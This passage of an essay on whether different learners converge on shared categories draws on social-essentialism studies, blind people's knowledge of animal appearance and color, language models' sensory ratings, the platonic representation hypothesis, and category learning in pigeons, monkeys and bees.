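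Vezo adults agreed with North Americans about species and about which bodily traits children inherit, but they had a different theory of social groups. They thought that what people do and what religion they practice, rather than birth, make them Vezo or Karany (a group descended mainly from traders from the Indian subcontinent). Vezo children, however, tended to treat the difference between the two groups as inborn. They are very unlikely to have learned this from adults who believed the opposite, so it is good evidence for a bias that children bring with them.

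The same children mostly did not treat the difference between the Vezo and the Masikoro, their farming neighbors inland, as inborn, so the bias does not apply to every named group. They may have believed that the difference between the Vezo and the Karany was inborn because the Karany look more different from the Vezo than the Masikoro do, though they might also have noticed who marries whom. The bias is also not permanent, since these children were growing up to share the adults' theory.

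What people say about nature and upbringing can mislead in either direction. Tsoloo talked as if only upbringing counted, but his other answers implied a hidden nature. In *Are we all natural dualists?*, Astuti (2001) found that Vezo adults' statements seemed to mix biological and social processes, but the adults kept the two apart when she tested what they inferred from particular cases.

### Where children apply the idea

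In 2009 Marjorie Rhodes and Susan Gelman compared an urban and a rural community in the United States, with 435 participants aged 5 to 18. They described a character from far away who, like all his friends, says two things are the same kind. They then asked whether he could be right. Even young children said he could not be right about a cat and a dog, but they were more willing to accept his view of artifacts such as furniture.

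For people, the answers depended on age and place. Five- and seven-year-olds in both communities treated gender as a natural division. At 10 and 17 the rural participants still did, but the urban ones did so less. Race began low in both communities, then rose with age in the rural one and stayed low in the urban one. Gelman cautions that "urban" and "rural" cover differences in diversity, income, education and politics, so the comparison does not identify the cause. Her review describes similar contrasts elsewhere:

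| Place | Category | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Israel | Race | Essentialism rose with age in the United States and fell in Israel |
| Massachusetts and Hawai'i, ages 4 to 11 | Race | It rose with age only in Massachusetts |
| Northern Ireland, ages 8 to 10 | Catholic or Protestant | It appeared mainly among children at segregated schools |
| Chile, kindergarten | Poverty | Only children from richer families consistently called poverty inherited and permanent |

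The variation has limits. In *Essentialization of Social Categories Across Development in Two Cultures*, Davoodi, Soley and colleagues asked 74 children in Turkey, 73 in the United States and 223 adults across both countries about gender, nationality, religion, wealth and support for a sports team. Participants in the two countries ranked the five categories in much the same order by how natural they seemed, even though attitudes in the two places differed sharply. In an earlier survey, 51% of people in Istanbul, but only 7.5% in New England, had agreed that men should have more right to scarce jobs. Shared biology could explain the similar rankings, but so could similar institutions, since both countries record a person's sex at birth but not the team they support.

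*The Development of Social Essentialism*, a review of research on children, supports the claim that people everywhere tend to attribute hidden natures to some human groups, and reports that this tendency appears by the age of five. The evidence on race, religion and wealth goes against the separate claim that people everywhere attribute hidden natures to the same groups.

The first claim does not support the idea that the groups are natural. If the tendency comes from children themselves, people will agree that ethnic groups have inner natures whether or not they do, and biologists have found no such natures. The agreement is learner-driven and, on this point, mistaken. The tendency is inaccurate even about animals, since no hidden property is common to all members of a species and to nothing else, as both Gelman and Gil-White point out. It works better for animals than for ethnic groups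 because animals' visible and hidden properties do go together, so someone who learns a new fact about one beaver can usually extend it to others.

Gil-White argues that the tendency is useful for human groups as well. Where people marry within their group and bring up children in its customs, descent is a good guide to how a stranger will bargain or what will offend her. Suppose that 99 in 100 children of Kazakh parents grow up among Kazakhs. A learner that predicted the children's language from their parentage alone would almost always be right, and so would one that predicted it from their upbringing. The two predictions would differ only for the child raised elsewhere, so only that case could show which learner had the cause right.

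### Whether the tendency is the same everywhere

Some recent work casts doubt on a single universal habit of attributing essences to groups. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented group, using general statements of the same form as "boys like blue". Some children heard about biological properties and others about cultural ones. Children of all ages concluded that the properties were not accidental. But the four- and five-year-olds thought that members learned them from other people, while the older children tended to attribute biological properties to birth and cultural ones to learning.

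This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that young children assume groups have a hidden nature unless someone corrects them. They may assume only that members of a named group have something in common for a reason, then look for clues to that reason. The Vezo children could have done this too, if the Karany's appearance suggested a biological reason. A researcher who describes a group by its members' blood or bodies supplies such a clue, so the wording of a task can produce some of the essentialism the task was meant to detect.

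The content of essentialist beliefs also differs between societies. In *Social essentialism in the United States and China*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2022) noted that most evidence of variation came from Western societies. Xu and other colleagues (2025) then compared Chinese and American children aged three to six. As they got older, the American children increasingly saw a group's features as inborn and fixed, while the Chinese children increasingly saw its members as alike. Haslam and colleagues had 40 students rate social categories on nine aspects of essentialism, and the ratings fell into two clusters, one mostly about sharp, natural boundaries and the other mostly about how similar the members are. A test that measures only one of these may miss what people in another society believe.

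### Conventions that come to predict behavior

A learner without human biases might still use race, because once people act on a category, it predicts what happens to the people in it. Some American states banned marriage between black and white people until the Supreme Court struck down the bans in 1967. From the 1930s, federal officials refused to insure mortgages in many black neighborhoods, which affected where families lived, where their children went to school and how much parents could leave their children.

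An extreme example shows how much structure a convention can create. Suppose officials assign each newborn in a town to group A or group B by tossing a coin. At first the letter predicts nothing, but employers, schools, landlords and parents act on it. Eventually, as a result, each of ten facts about an adult, such as street, school, job and choice of spouse, matches the pattern for that person's letter 90% of the time, and the exceptions are independent.

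A machine that never saw the letters could find two clusters in five of these facts and, by going with the majority, place 99.1% of people correctly. A second machine given only the other five facts would do equally well, and the two would agree on 98% of people. The letter accounts for all the dependence among the facts, and either set of five is nearly always enough to infer it. The letter, though first assigned by a coin toss, therefore comes close to meeting both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for a natural latent.

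A category can thus originate in convention and still be one that different learners converge on. Anyone who monitors traffic, for example, would find the seven-day week. A machine that modeled American cities from addresses, incomes and marriages would probably represent something close to the American category "black", including many people whose ancestry is largely European. With Brazilian data, it would probably find a more gradual division that followed color more closely. In both countries, it would only need to represent how other people treat those it grouped together, without assuming that they shared a hidden nature.

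Philosophers have often reserved the term "real kind" for categories that support general laws. *How We Divide the World* (Root, 2000) gives gold as an example that passes this test and jewelry as one that fails. Few categories in social science would pass, because what social scientists learn about them holds only in some places and periods. This restriction matters more for convergence than the label "real" does. Learners anywhere in the universe could study gold, but only those that observe the United States have a reason to form the American concept of race. Even for them, some of what they learn from records of the 1950s will no longer hold today.

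The philosopher Ian Hacking identified a further reason such categories are unstable. People can learn how others classify them and change in response, and experts may then have to revise the classification. Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his examples is multiple personality, which American psychiatrists began to diagnose more often in the 1970s. Patients at that time typically had two or three personalities. Within about a decade the average was 17, and doctors had come to expect large numbers.

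Racial categories also loop, in that classifying people can change the people classified. Brazil's federal universities began reserving places for black and brown students under a 2012 law. Some applicants whom others saw as white then claimed these places, and many universities set up panels to judge whether applicants looked black or brown. The panels gave applicants a new reason to care about a boundary that Brazilians had often left vague. If a university publishes its criteria, next year's applicants may describe themselves differently.

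## People born blind and models trained only on text

Torguud herders, Vezo fishers and museum visitors in Boston disagree about many things, but they all have two forward-facing eyes, a pair of grasping hands and a body between one and two meters tall. They live for decades, need food and sleep, and have brains built to the same plan. Any of these shared traits could explain a category that people share everywhere. For example, a person can shelter under a tree but not under a blade of grass, while an ant can shelter under either. A creature that lived for a week would never see a sapling grow into a tree, and might have no reason to put the two in the same category.

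Researchers need learners who differ in one of these respects, because surveying more human communities doesn't remove this problem. Animals with other senses usually differ in several respects at once, but people born blind lack one sense and share nearly everything else with sighted people. Fu and colleagues note that parts of the brain's organization for meaning are the same in people born blind as in sighted people.

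Blind people also share a language with the sighted people around them, so the two groups could agree for a reason that has little to do with the world or biology. A blind woman who knows that swans are white may know it only because someone told her. Researchers therefore have to find out how she learned this as well as whether she knows it.

### Thirty animals on Braille cards

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Each participant sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, by shape, by skin texture and by color. The researchers compared the two groups' piles using the same method as the container study. They also scored how easily sighted people could put each kind of pile into words, with a high score if people needed few words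 and agreed on them.

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | .81 | .11 |
| Skin texture | .77 | .17 |
| Color | .35 | .47 |

Blind people did worst on color, the easiest aspect of appearance to describe. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it. Sighted people made piles of white, pink, black or gray animals, but blind people did not. On shape, the two groups agreed about as well as they did on habitat (.83), which people can learn without sight.

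Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. Blind participants' mistakes fit this account, since between 30 and 50% of them said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference from kind was sometimes more accurate than sight. For example, 55% of blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, compared with 20% of sighted participants.

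The method works for shape because an animal's kind predicts its shape fairly well, but it fails for color because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. These are facts about animals, so the pattern of successes and failures is some evidence of structure in the world. Shape, skin, habitat and ancestry are correlated, so a learner that lacks direct access to one of them can infer much of it from the others. Color is less correlated with them, which leaves a learner without eyes little to infer it from.

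The study shows that someone who has never seen a bird can use the concept to make good predictions. It does not show convergence, because blind people learned from other English speakers which animals are birds instead of discovering the category independently. The study also did not test how they classify animals by kind.

There are other possible explanations for the trouble with color. The philosopher John Locke argued that a blind person can learn a statue's shape from a description because she has felt shapes, but has no experience to attach to the word "white". Kim and colleagues could not rule out this explanation. People may also seldom mention ordinary colors, which could make them hard to learn from conversation even if they are easy to describe. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites work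 on text in which unusual colors, such as green for bananas, come up more often than usual ones.

People can also know an object's color without relying on it to judge which things are similar. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when they sorted them.

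Blind and sighted people agree most on broad categories. Both groups separated birds, sea animals and land mammals, but only sighted people used shape to separate gorillas, bears, pandas and sloths from other four-legged animals. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025), blind and sighted people's similarity judgments also differed more for pairs such as crow and dove than for pairs of places such as swamp and bay.

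Touch seems to partly compensate for the lack of sight. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind and sighted participants acted out words silently. The blind participants produced gestures less often for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but equally often for handheld objects. This suggests that blind and sighted people have more similar concepts of things they can handle, such as bottles, than of things they can't, such as hippos.

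### Why fairy tale books are colorful

Hauptman and colleagues tested inference more directly by asking 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colors each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, color helped only one object serve its purpose, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers.

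Blind and sighted participants both gave more colors to the objects that benefit from them. On average, a blind participant's answers correlated at .59 with those of a separate sighted group, and a sighted participant's answers at .72. One sighted person explained that the fairy tale books at home were colorful, while a blind person reasoned that such books are for children and that colors catch a child's attention.

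Blind people can reason about color as sighted people do without knowing what color particular objects are. The National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) describes research in which blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to have the same color, and why. Hauptman and colleagues mention a study in which only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow. Blind people can infer that two bananas match in color, but someone has to tell them that the color is yellow.

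The inference about books depends on knowing what publishers want and what children like. A machine with no information about either would have no basis for predicting that a fairy tale book is colorful. In this case, blind and sighted people agree because they understand the same human purposes.

### Two kinds of color knowledge in the brain

People who say the same things can know them in different ways. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared the brain basis of color knowledge in sighted people and in people blind from birth or an early age. According to *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (Lu, Wang and Bi, 2023), the study found that the posterior fusiform gyrus represents the colors of objects only in sighted people, while a region in the dorsal anterior temporal lobe represents them in both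 groups. Sighted people thus seem to hold the fact that roses are red in two forms, and blind people in one.

Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red the way everyone learns about quarks or justice, through words. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025), blind adults' brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to an abstract word such as "freedom", and in a third way to "rain", which blind people can feel. They appear to treat a rainbow as a physical thing they can't perceive, so quarks seem a better comparison than justice.

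Researchers are still working out how language and perception interact in knowledge of objects. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) concludes that even knowledge stored in visual areas requires a connection with the language system. But *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) found knowledge of objects' colors in monkeys, which have no developed language system. If both are right, people's sensory knowledge has come to depend on language in a way that monkeys' does not.

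### Language models asked about smell and movement

A blind person still has touch, hearing, taste and smell. A model trained only on text has none of these, so it is a purer test of what words alone can convey.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, gave four models the same rating tasks that people had done earlier, covering about 4,442 words. Typical questions were how arousing "flower" is, and how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso. They then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The seven general scales gave 28 comparisons, one for each model on each scale.

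| Type of scale | Examples | Comparisons | Model matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Valence, arousal, size | 28 | 16 (57%) |
| Sensory | Sight, smell, touch | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Motor | Hand, foot, torso | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because individual ratings are noisy and a model that has learned from many people's writing may come close to the average opinion, which is less noisy. If two people's ratings correlate at .50, then under the usual assumptions each person's ratings correlate with the true average at √.50, or about .71. A model that reproduced the average would agree with people better than they agree with each other. The failures on the sensory and motor scales are therefore more informative than the successes on the general ones.

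All six sensory and motor matches came from GPT-4, which Xu and colleagues believe learned from images as well as text. Compared with GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone, GPT-4 improved most on scales related to vision, and a scale's connection with vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement. For Google's two models, it explained only 26%. Images probably helped, but they can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4 also nearly reached the human level on taste, where GPT-3.5 had fallen far short, and photographs don't record taste. GPT-4 was a stronger model in general, and it may have learned more from the same kind of text.

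Hauptman and colleagues also gave their color task to a version of GPT-4, which they describe as trained only on text. Its answers correlated at about .50 with those of both blind and sighted people. The two studies describe GPT-4 in ways that are hard to reconcile, and without OpenAI's training records, nobody outside the company can be sure that the model learned about colors only from words. One of its explanations, about instruction manuals, began with "Most I've seen". The model had never looked at a manual and took the phrase from the people who wrote its training text.

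More recent models do better when researchers ask about a sense directly. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, by having them rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as color, touch and emotion. Larger models did better, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at .76. The ratings of two groups of people would correlate at about .89.

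The same models did much worse when asked for free associations with abstract words such as "justice". The researchers sorted the answers into four types: sensory or motor, emotional, social, and verbal association. No model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at more than .37, compared with an estimated correlation of about .97 between two groups of people. Models gave too many verbal associations and too few emotional ones, and model size made no reliable difference. Like the blind people who could name a banana's color but didn't sort by it, the models had information that they didn't use unprompted.

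The gap between .37 and .97 exaggerates how unlike a person the models are. The .97 compares the averages of two groups, and one person's answers would correlate much less closely with a group's average. The models also worked from English translations of the original German words, but translation is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because a second experiment with other words gave a best result of .33 against a human figure of .91. The models came from different companies but resembled one another far more than they resembled people, so they converged in a sense, though not on the human pattern.

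In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) found that training GPT-4o-mini on human ratings could close much of the gap between how the model and people arranged English words by their sensory and motor ratings. The correlation between the two arrangements rose from .192 to .724 after training on English speakers' ratings. Training on Dutch speakers' ratings raised it to .577, which means that much of what the model learned was not specific to one language.

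The result has two plausible readings. The model may have lacked something that only people with bodies could supply, or it may already have contained the information and learned from the ratings what the question meant. Before training, its ratings of how visual words are had a slightly negative correlation with people's (−.08). A model that can describe a rainbow must have some information that people see rainbows, so the second reading probably explains part of the gain. On either reading, the model's answers became more like people's because it was trained on human ratings.

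### The platonic representation hypothesis

Language models' failures on sensory scales might matter less if networks grow more alike as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that this is happening, and that networks trained on different data, such as photographs and text, are converging on one representation of the reality that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things; photographs and text would correspond to the shadows.

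The hypothesis claims that successful networks represent things alike, and that they do so because their common representation reflects reality. The first claim could be true without the second.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They also compared language models with vision models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better resembled vision models more closely.

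Huh and colleagues propose several reasons for convergence. A network that must do many tasks has fewer workable representations available than one that must do a few. A defender of natural abstractions can make the same argument about learners with several goals. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different sensors may limit convergence. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its color, and training cannot recover information that never reached the network. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has a similar limit, since it assumes that both learners share the relevant observations.

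### How the measure affects the answer

As with word embeddings in two languages, researchers cannot compare the two models' numbers directly, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbors. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures the vision model placed closest to it. For its caption, they found the ten other captions the language model placed closest to it. If two of the ten match, the overlap is .2. The score is the average overlap over all the pictures.

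Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, showed how much this score depends on the number of pictures. With the original 1,024 pairs, a vision model and a language model scored .135. With 15 million pairs to choose from, they scored .008, or about one shared neighbor in 125.

A small collection might include only one other car, which both models will place close to a picture of a car. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbors can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's can be captions about the same make of car, and both are reasonable matches.

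A defender could reply that the larger test is far harder. Two models that chose neighbors at random would share about 1% of them in the small collection and less than one in a million in the large one. Agreement rose from about 14 times the chance level to roughly 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues answer that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Their stronger evidence is that pairs of vision models kept agreeing as the collection grew, which shows that models can pass the test, at least when both take images as input.

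Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but different arrangements within them. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in people. Blind and sighted people both recognized birds and land mammals but grouped the land mammals differently. Koepke and colleagues compare their result to overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the separate perceptual worlds of different animals.

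Broad agreement may be enough to show that learners would share a concept such as "tree" or "dog". The failure to agree on makes and poses of cars counts against a single representation of reality, but it is weaker evidence about everyday categories.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the re-examination that EPFL publicized, also found that larger networks tend to get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. After the researchers corrected for this, most of the evidence that whole representations converge disappeared, but agreement about close neighbors remained. Koepke and colleagues suspect that this agreement is also coarse, because in a collection of about a thousand pictures, even a picture's ten closest neighbors are often not very similar to it.

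Researchers also disagree about what counts as convergence. The neighbor score records which pictures are close but not how close they are. Suppose one model places a dog 1 unit from a wolf and 2 from a cat, and another places it 1 unit from the wolf and 50 from the cat. The order of neighbors is the same, but in the second model the cat is hardly similar to the dog. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that a rise in one score does not mean that the representations have become more alike in every respect. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

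Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text seem to share a good deal of coarse structure. The evidence that they all approach a single representation is much weaker than it looked in 2024.

### Human choices in the training data

Even strong agreement between these networks would be limited evidence about the world, because people made the data for both. Text records the distinctions that writers thought worth making. Photographers choose their subjects, tend to center them in the frame, and usually shoot from about head height. Someone who photographs a dog on a lawn has already separated the dog from the grass, and a network trained on millions of such pictures can learn to make the same separation without any text. Captions add names at the level of detail that people find useful, such as "dog" instead of "mammal" or "three-year-old spaniel".

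Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained on pictures together with text agreed with language models more than other vision models did. The agreement fell when researchers trained these models further to sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. These results suggest that the agreement depended on what people had written about the pictures as well as on what the pictures showed.

Galton's problem applies here too. A vision model and a language model have no common ancestor in the ordinary sense, but humans produced the data for both, often on the same websites. When both models group dogs together, the cause may be similarities among dogs or the way people photographed and described them.

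People's choices about what to photograph can't fully explain the agreement. Those choices could not make dogs look alike, and a network given pictures of unrelated things would have little to generalize from. But nobody can tell from these networks how much of the agreement comes from people's choices and how much from real similarities among the things photographed.

### What a fairer test would involve

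A better experiment would use data that people had not already divided into things. Models trained on three-dimensional shapes go a small way towards this. Koepke and colleagues cite work by Hadgi and colleagues (2025), who found that the representations of such models matched those of text models less closely unless researchers first selected suitable parts of them. But the shapes also reflect human choices, because people usually choose which objects to scan or design.

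Researchers could go further by placing sensors in a forest at random coordinates, so that nobody decides what to point them at. One model might receive laser distance measurements, and another might receive ground vibrations and atmospheric gas concentrations. Each would learn to predict later readings and readings at nearby locations, without any words, photographs or labels.

The researchers could then test how many labeled examples each model needed to learn "tree", and how many it needed to learn an equally common but arbitrary category, such as one made up of some oaks, some boulders and some patches of moss. If five examples were enough for trees and the arbitrary category took thousands, the models must have come close to the concept of a tree before anyone supplied the label. The researchers should also run the test on an untrained network, in case trees are easy to pick out from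 the raw signals.

The test should include doubtful cases such as bamboo, palms and tall shrubs as well as clear ones such as oaks. It should also vary the time between readings. Readings taken every second would mostly show wind and passing animals, while yearly readings could show a sapling's growth.

Some human influence would remain, because engineers decided what the sensors can detect and foresters may have planted the trees. Researchers could reduce it by using several kinds of sensor and several forests. They could also run the experiment in a recycling plant, to compare trees with bottles and jars.

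## Categories learned by pigeons, monkeys and bees

Blind people and language models learn much of what they know about the visible world from other people's words. A pigeon can learn to pick out photographs of trees without anyone describing trees to it, and some animals have senses that people lack. But researchers can't ask a pigeon what it thinks a tree is. They have to train it, so the experiments still depend on human choices about training.

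In the standard experiment, a hungry animal sees photographs one at a time and gets food for responding to those that show a particular kind of thing, such as a person. Once it mostly ignores the other photographs, the researchers show it new ones. An animal that had only memorized the training pictures would have to guess. Urcuioli's *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence* describes how Herrnstein and Loveland did this with pigeons in 1964. The people in their slides varied in number, size, position and clothing, yet the pigeons soon pecked rapidly at slides with people and much less at those without, even when the slides were new.

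In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) extended the method to trees, bodies of water and one particular woman. Each of the eleven pigeons took part in one of the three experiments. Each experiment used between 1,600 and 1,840 photographs, half of which showed the target, often small, off-center or partly hidden. The water ranged from the Atlantic Ocean to obscure puddles. Pecking earned food only if the picture contained the target, and pecking at a picture without it kept that picture on the screen longer.

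After about 75 daily sessions, the researchers ran ten sessions with new pictures only. They estimated how often the pigeons would peck faster at a picture with the target than at one without it. Guessing would give 50%. The pigeons' typical scores averaged 85% for trees and 79% for both water and the woman, about the same as in sessions that included familiar pictures.

No single feature explains these scores. The pigeons recognized trees that weren't green or leafy, and rejected a vine on a cement wall and a leafy stalk of celery.

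In *Conceptual Behavior in Pigeons*, Bhatt, Wasserman and colleagues (1988) taught pigeons four categories at once. In one version, a pigeon saw a slide of a cat, a flower, a car or a chair and had to peck the correct one of four keys, so chance accuracy was 25%. After training on ten slides per category, sixteen pigeons reliably classified new slides, though less accurately than the training slides. In another experiment, eight pigeons learned the categories from 2,000 slides without seeing any slide twice.

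### What the pigeons may have learned

One objection is that the experimenters chose the categories. They used food to teach the pigeons which pictures to treat alike, much as a parent uses words to teach a child. The pigeons' success therefore shows that they can learn the human category, but not that they would have formed it without training.

Two control experiments that Urcuioli describes partly answer this. In the first, researchers assigned the same kinds of pictures to the four keys arbitrarily, so that one flower might go with the top left key and another with the bottom right. Pigeons learned this more slowly and less accurately. In the second, pigeons had to peck one key for some flowers and a different key for the rest, and likewise for cats. When they made a mistake about a flower, they usually pecked the key for the other flowers instead of a key for cats. The rewards had taught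 them to keep the two sets of flowers apart, so their tendency to confuse the sets must have come from the pictures and how pigeons see them.

The animal may also rely on a different cue from the one the experimenter intended. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a learner that has to put a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule could be "bird or fish", but "flies or swims" fits just as well. To find out which rule the learner uses, the experimenter would have to test it with a penguin rather than another flamingo. In 1988, D'Amato and Van Sant trained capuchin monkeys to pick out slides of people. The monkeys succeeded with new slides, but their mistakes suggested that they relied partly on features such as red patches. A monkey that looks for red patches can do well on new pictures as long as red patches and people tend to appear together.

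Herrnstein and colleagues checked for irrelevant cues by choosing sets of new pictures that they themselves found easy or hard. On the hard set, nine of the eleven pigeons fell roughly to chance. This rules out cues such as a click from the equipment for nearly all the birds, but it is weaker evidence that the birds used the human rule. A picture in which trees are barely visible would also be hard for a bird looking for a certain texture.

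The researchers also kept shrubs and bushes out of the tree pictures to avoid ambiguous cases, so the pigeons' category could have included shrubs without lowering their scores. Success with new pictures shows that an animal has learned something more general than a list of the training pictures, and that its rule agrees with ours over the range of pictures tested. It does not show where the animal would draw the boundary, or whether it expects a trunk to have roots.

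The number of examples an animal needs is more revealing. Urcuioli cites an experiment in which pigeons that had learned one picture per category could only guess how to classify new pictures, while those that had learned twelve per category were very accurate. Twelve pictures per category are far too few to single out one rule from all the possible ways of dividing photographs, so pigeons, like people learning the word "dog", must start with a fairly short list of candidate rules.

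Herrnstein and colleagues thought that genes supply part of this narrowing. They proposed a general constraint rather than an inborn concept of each thing, since pigeons could hardly be born with a category for one young woman in Massachusetts. They concluded that two organisms that form equivalent categories from the same pictures must share genetic constraints as well as the pictures. That conclusion now looks wrong. In 1976 they doubted that anyone could yet get a machine to recognize acorns or cats, but neural networks now do so routinely and share no genes with pigeons or people. A learner still needs some constraint, but it need not be inherited.

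### Which rules monkeys find hard

Wang describes a recent study at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which the same three monkeys sorted pictures by more than ten rules, such as animate or inanimate, indoor or outdoor, and physically large or small, over about 315,000 trials. They learned common categories in two or three days and applied them to kinds of object they had not seen in training. Controls indicated that they did not rely on a single cue such as color or fur.

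The monkeys learned more slowly and generalized poorly when the researchers divided the objects at random. They also failed to generalize a rule that separated objects of Eastern cultures from those of Western cultures, which people found easy. The monkeys' answers were closest to those of neural networks trained on images alone, while people's were closest to those of networks trained to match images with language.

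These failures make the successes more informative, because they show that reward cannot teach a monkey just any human category in a few days. The rules that the monkeys generalized rest on some visible regularity, while the cultural rule depends largely on convention. As Wang points out, the successes do not show that the monkeys understood what it means to be alive, since they may have learned only what living things look like.

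### Colors without names

Color is a good test of how much shared biology can make two learners' categories agree, because macaques have almost the same color vision as people but no language. If human color categories came from vision alone, macaques should have them too. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, looked for them in four macaques. In each trial, a monkey saw a disc in one of 64 hues, waited less than a second, and then chose among four discs by looking at one. Only an exact match earned a reward. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

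If a monkey has a category centered on orange, then when it makes a mistake it should tend to choose a hue closer to orange than the one it saw. Averaged over the four monkeys, mistakes did lean toward two hues, a peach and a teal. In similar tasks, English speakers' mistakes lean toward four or five hues.

Uneven spacing between the hues could produce the same bias without any category. The 64 hues were equally far apart on a standard color scale, but equal steps on the scale may not look equal. If the hues around teal look more alike than the scale implies, monkeys will confuse them more often and their mistakes will cluster there. If the monkeys do have a category, they should mistake an outlying hue for a central one more often than the reverse, whereas uneven spacing should make the two mistakes equally common.

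The researchers fitted a model of each explanation to the data, along with one that assumed neither. Lower scores mean a better fit, and only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Data | Neither | Categories | Uneven spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four monkeys together | 199,397 | 198,005 | 196,792 |
| The monkey with a pea-green bias | 97,181 | 96,352 | 95,242 |
| People | 76,563 | 74,864 | 75,585 |

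Uneven spacing best explained the biases the monkeys shared, so Garside and colleagues concluded that macaques have no color categories in common. Categories explained people's biases better than spacing did, though both probably play a part. One monkey also seemed to have a private category for pea green, because its mistakes around that hue were lopsided. The spacing model still fit this monkey's data best overall, so the evidence for a private category comes from only one region of the color circle.

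Four monkeys are a small sample, and most of the human data came from a version of the task in which people chose from a continuous ring of colors. Still, the result counts against the idea that eyes like ours automatically lead to categories like ours. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* cites the macaque study as a challenge to earlier findings, such as work in which pigeons switched from one color group to another at much the same hues even after the researchers changed the training colors.

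Language is one plausible source of human agreement on color categories, but experience with important colored objects may also create such categories. In *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) describe two monkeys trained for nine years on twelve shapes in six hues. Each monkey then showed four to six biases in color matching, compared with two in untrained monkeys. The researchers could not determine how much of this came from categories and how much from uneven spacing of the colors. The biases also fell at somewhat different colors in the two trained monkeys, although both had the same kind of eyes and had learned the same objects.

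### Concepts that cross the senses

All the pigeons and monkeys in these experiments used sight. A concept that an animal learns through one sense and applies through another is better evidence for convergence between learners with different sensors.

Giurfa, Zhang, Jenett and their coauthors (2001) tested honeybees in a Y-shaped maze in *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect*. Each bee passed a colored disc at the entrance and then chose between two discs, one in each arm (*Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees*). Some bees found sugar solution behind the disc that matched the one at the entrance, and others found it behind the disc that differed. When the researchers replaced the colors with vertical or horizontal black-and-white stripes, which these bees had not met in training, the bees still followed the rule. Bees could also learn the rule with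 smells and apply it to things they saw. According to *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, nobody had shown this even in non-human primates.

A bee may need only a simple brain mechanism to learn sameness and difference. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* presents a small network, modeled on the insect brain, that learns both. Perhaps a color or smell the bee has just met produces a weaker response the second time, and the bee learns to approach or avoid whatever feels familiar. Its concept would be much more limited than that of a person who can say that two coins are the same size but differ in value, but the bee would still have a rule that worked for colors, stripes and smells.

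Bumblebees can also transfer information about shape between senses. Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka, in *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses* (2020), trained some bees to tell cubes from spheres by touch in the dark, and others by sight in the light, where they could not touch the objects. Each group could then tell the shapes apart using only the other sense. The researchers concluded that bees must have an internal representation of shape that is not specific to either sense. Solvi cautioned, in Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense and later recognise it*, that this does not mean bees experience the world as people do.

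The bees had to tell apart only two shapes, so they might have relied on one property, such as corners. But they would still have had to connect how a corner feels with how it looks. They may have learned that connection earlier, since bees both see and touch the flowers they land on.

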